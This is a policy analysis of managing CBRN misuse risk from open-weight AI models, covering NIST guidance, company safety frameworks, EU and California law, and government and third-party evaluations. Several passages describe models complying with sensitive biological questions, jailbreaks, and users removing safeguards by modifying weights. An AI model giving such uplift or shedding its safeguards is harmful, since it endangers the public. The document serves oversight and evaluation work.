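Publishing the weights affects some of these objectives much more than others. Identifying, planning and measuring happen before release, so an open-weight developer can do them as well as any other. Protection against theft matters only until release, after which anyone can download the weights. Before then, a thief could publish them and take the release decision away from the developer.

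Releasing a model's weights weakens monitoring the most. The institute suggests that open-weight developers set up a way for people to report misuse, work with hosting sites against versions altered for harmful purposes, and decide in advance how incidents will influence future models. It also recommends considering a staged release and warns that the options for undoing a release are "severely limited". Managing the risk of an open-weight model therefore depends almost entirely on the first five objectives.

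A larger weakness is that each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The institute explains how to estimate the remaining risk and compare it with the organisation's "risk tolerance", but it doesn't set that tolerance. Two developers could follow every recommendation and make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

The institute also gives other organisations some of the work. A company that adapts a model can use the original developer's risk information as a starting point and assess its own use. Hosting sites can write and enforce rules against misuse. Outside evaluators check developers' work and help set standards, while government agencies study the most sensitive risks in classified settings and enforce the law. The division is sensible, but the institute gives these groups far less guidance than it gives the original developer, even though these groups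 have most of the remaining control once the weights are public.

### A draft that most commenters liked

The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and revised it after more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft, from January 2025, puts more emphasis on marginal risk and is easier for open-model developers to apply in proportion to the risk. It also adds the guidance for other organisations, an appendix on cyber misuse and another on chemical and biological misuse, but no appendix on radiological or nuclear misuse.

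The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, says NIST adopted many of the Alliance's recommendations on the first draft. Chan and Anderljung, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI commenting in their own names, also welcomed that draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) called the second draft "a marked improvement". The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised its new guidance for other organisations and its greater detail on what should happen when.

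Support from groups with such different priorities suggests that the sequence of steps is not very controversial. But guidelines are also easier to agree on when they are voluntary and let each company set its own limit.

The comment period closed on March 15, 2025. A year later, NIST still presented the document as a draft, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. The guidelines also lost part of their official basis in January 2025, when, as Özcan and colleagues note, President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order they carried out. Developers can still use the draft as a detailed proposal, but it is not a settled US standard.

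### How other structures divide the work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which involved more than 100 independent experts and 30 countries, uses four components instead of seven objectives: risk identification, analysis, mitigation and governance. Governance provides accountability for the other three, mainly through documentation and transparency. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the report also sorts protective measures into four layers: changes to training, safeguards at deployment, monitoring after deployment, and societal resilience.

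AI 800-1 covers most of the same topics, but resilience is more prominent in the international report. This matters for open-weight models because resilience does not depend on controlling the model.

Tse and colleagues designed their structure for open-weight models. They started from an existing Chinese framework for frontier AI and proposed an alternative to each step that relied on the developer's control. Their six stages are risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Besides the red lines for unacceptable outcomes, they use "yellow lines" as early warnings that a developer should strengthen its precautions.

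They decide how much margin of safety an open release needs by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could cope. They set the warning level lower for open models partly because an open-weight developer can know very little about where people will use the model.

The structures cover the stages of the model lifecycle differently. For the international report, the table shows the four layers of measures because the report's components can apply at any stage.

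| Structure | Design | Training | Release | Downstream adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. AI Safety Institute (AI 800-1) | Forecasts of abilities, threat profiles | Repeated tests, data filtering | Safeguards, margin of safety, staged release | Misuse reports, work with hosting sites |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No separate layer | Changes to training | Safeguards at deployment | Monitoring, societal resilience |
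| Tse and colleagues | Risk analysis and precautions before development | Precautions during development | Risk analysis and precautions at deployment | Further analysis and precautions |
| Company frameworks | Thresholds chosen in advance | Tests against the thresholds | Safeguards that the thresholds require | Mostly monitoring, which works best on a hosted service |

### What remains of a company threshold after an open release

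Company safety frameworks became common after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. They usually set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company has to apply certain safeguards, and if it can't, it should stop development or deployment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that a company should justify the safeguard it pairs with each threshold by showing that the remaining risk would be tolerable.

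The companies' thresholds vary so much that a model could plausibly cross one company's threshold and not another's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares their wording on biological risk. Anthropic has one threshold for producing chemical or biological weapons that already exist and another for producing novel ones. Google DeepMind has a single CBRN threshold, which a model reaches if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's High threshold refers to novices and known threats.

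One way to compare such thresholds is to estimate the harm each would allow. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses an attack tree, which is a diagram of the routes an attacker could take, and adds up the results:

expected harm = sum of (probability of each outcome × harm from that outcome)

Suppose a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and a one-in-10,000 chance of 100 deaths. The expected toll is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 deaths, nearly all of it from the less likely outcome. If a company's threshold refers to "severe" harm without a number, it is unclear whether the company would tolerate this risk. The formula makes the question precise, but the probabilities still have to come from the uncertain kinds of evidence described in earlier sections.

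Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed its chemical and biological thresholds. This is defensible because models improve quickly and a fixed test can become a poor measure of the real danger, but it removes one way for outsiders to check the company's decision. Gupta and colleagues wanted testers to set thresholds before collecting data for this reason.

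Publishing the weights causes a deeper problem for these frameworks. Stelling and colleagues divide the safeguards into containment (preventing theft of the weights), deployment measures (such as filters and usage monitoring), and assurance processes (providing positive evidence that a system is safe). An open release ends containment and lets users disable most deployment measures, which leaves assurance, usually in the form of a safety case.

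Safety cases for frontier AI commonly argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards will prevent harm even if it has them, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Only the first argument is very persuasive for an open-weight model. Its developer therefore has to show that the model could not help an attacker much even after modification, which has been the hardest claim to establish in uplift trials.

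### How good are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 54%.

The 54% figure is more useful than the low median. The standard was demanding, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But at least one company has already committed to each practice behind the 54%, so other companies can't easily claim those practices are impossible.

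The gap was widest for governance, where the median score was 20% and a framework combining the best practices would score 75%. Most frameworks did not describe a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many avoided firm commitments by using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and some had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

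These scores measure companies' written commitments. A company could break those commitments or follow others it never published. Scoring also involves judgement, and Anthropic and Meta have since revised their frameworks. The ratings are best read as a measure of how much an outsider could hold each company to in 2025, not of how dangerous its models were.

### What the law requires

The European Union and California have both given company frameworks some legal force. The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and open-weight models are not exempt. A developer can show compliance by signing the code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain risk management criteria.

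Özcan and colleagues report that, besides safeguards before release, the code encourages clear documentation and warnings for people who will build on an open-weight model. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could begin enforcing them in August 2026.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage risks, including those from models they use only internally. The law applies whether or not a developer publishes its weights. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

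Neither law requires a regulator to approve a model before its developer publishes the weights. Both rely heavily on what the company writes in its framework, which gives companies a reason to be vague, especially in California. Regulators can enforce a precise promise, but it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate". The EU code's criteria limit this problem somewhat, but Stelling and colleagues wrote before the Commission could enforce the duties, so their account cannot show how strictly regulators apply them.

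Other governments had done less when Özcan and colleagues reviewed their rules in July 2025. The United States relied on voluntary guidance. The United Kingdom had no law aimed at open-weight models, though a law on advanced AI was expected that year. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services covered open and closed models, but focused on matters such as content, intellectual property and users' rights rather than testing for unexpected abilities.

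### What government evaluators publish

Governments can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, because they can download it like anyone else. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, CAISI ran the model on its own servers and asked it sensitive biological questions from a private set. AI graders judged whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct.

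GLM-5.2 complied more often and gave more detail than the American models, but it complied less often than the other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The American models had the filters that ordinary customers encounter, so the results show what users face in practice, not how the models would compare without filters.

CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts and not versions without built-in safeguards. This is surprising because the institute CAISI replaced had recommended fine-tuning models during tests and considering attackers with access to the weights. The report also contains no test of how much the model could help with CBRN weapons. Its scientific tests measure general knowledge and reasoning.

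Other government assessments have left out CBRN misuse. CAISI tested the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics. The Decoder reports that the UK's AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks. AISI has published research on data filtering in open-weight protein models, which is useful for assessing that safeguard but is not an assessment of a leading language model. Both institutes may have done more CBRN testing than they have made public.

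According to Tse and colleagues, China's national standards body, TC260, recommends that developers of open models work more closely with open-source communities. It also calls for clearer rules on disclosing risks, prohibited uses and who is responsible for security.

For closed models, private evaluators do some of this work before release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, SecureBio delivered its final report a week later, and the model came out on November 17. SecureBio also tested an unreleased version with no biological safeguards, which is close to what an assessor of an open-weight model needs.

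The whole process, including OpenAI's fix for the weak refusals, took 22 days. An open-weight developer could invite similar scrutiny, though it would have good reason to allow more time. Such arrangements also depend on the developer's cooperation. A government can test the weights without that cooperation once they are available to download, but its findings would come too late to stop the release.

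### What developers report

Casper and colleagues checked how many widely used open-weight models came with any account of the main technical safeguards. On October 15, 2025, they identified the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a foundation model that year. They took each organisation's most downloaded model, or its whole family if the models shared documentation, and read the technical reports and model cards.

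| Safety measure | Model families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Data curation | 6 of 10 |
| Training to make safeguards harder to remove | 0 of 10 |
| Modified-model testing | 1 of 10 |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Provenance methods | 0 of 10 |

Only the gpt-oss family had modified-model testing. Even the figure for data curation is generous, because some of the six descriptions concerned later stages of training, and filtering seems to work best during pretraining.

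Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it, and they did not intend the count as a scorecard. They suggest that the gaps may exist because developers are not using these methods, are using them without saying so, or do not yet have good enough methods. The last explanation is plausible for provenance, where no method is both reliable and practical at scale. It is a weak justification for not testing modified versions, since OpenAI had already run such tests.

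The count is also better evidence about reporting in general than about CBRN risk. Casper and colleagues chose models by popularity, so some are small and may have little dangerous ability to report on. They did not count separate filter models, which Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published alongside their main models. The sample is from 2025, but there are signs that the habit has continued. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results from safeguard tests for GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model at its release in June 2026. Five months later, Z.ai published its framework with Concordia AI, and its next major release will be a good test of whether the company follows it.

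Standard documentation templates might help, because readers would notice a blank section more easily than a missing one, although a template would not make anyone fill the section in. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST released draft guidance and templates for public AI documentation in July, took comments until September, and plans to pass a later version to a standards organisation.

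### Which findings should stay confidential?

Organisations deliberately leave some details of CBRN tests out of their reports, because a full account could show an attacker what to ask, which answers were right and which model gave them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises organisations to weigh the scientific value of each result against the danger of revealing it, and to consider whether details that are harmless separately could be harmful together. Export controls and rules on dual-use research may also limit what organisations can share and with whom.

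In the institute's view, the public can have as much detail on methods and results as is safe, and a limited group of organisations and evaluators can have more. In some cases, it holds that only national security authorities should see a finding.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, for example, says that the private cyber test has 30 requests and lists the kinds of activity they cover. It describes the biology test in two sentences, without giving the number of questions or their subjects. Withholding these details protects the test and prevents developers from training their models to pass it. But readers can't tell whether CAISI asked 20 questions or 2,000, or whether the questions covered anything that a textbook would not.

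Secrecy can also make published results look more reassuring than the full set. Developers have good reason to publish tests that find nothing alarming, but they have security reasons, and often commercial ones, to withhold tests that find real uplift. An independent evaluator with access to the confidential findings can correct for this, provided that the developer does not control what the evaluator may say about its overall conclusion.

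The institute suggests recording the testers' expertise, time, resources and level of access to the model for each attempt to defeat its safeguards, along with a general summary of how far they succeeded. Even without the questions or answers, a reader could then tell whether a reassuring result came from a week of prompting by generalists or from months of work by specialists who could change the weights.
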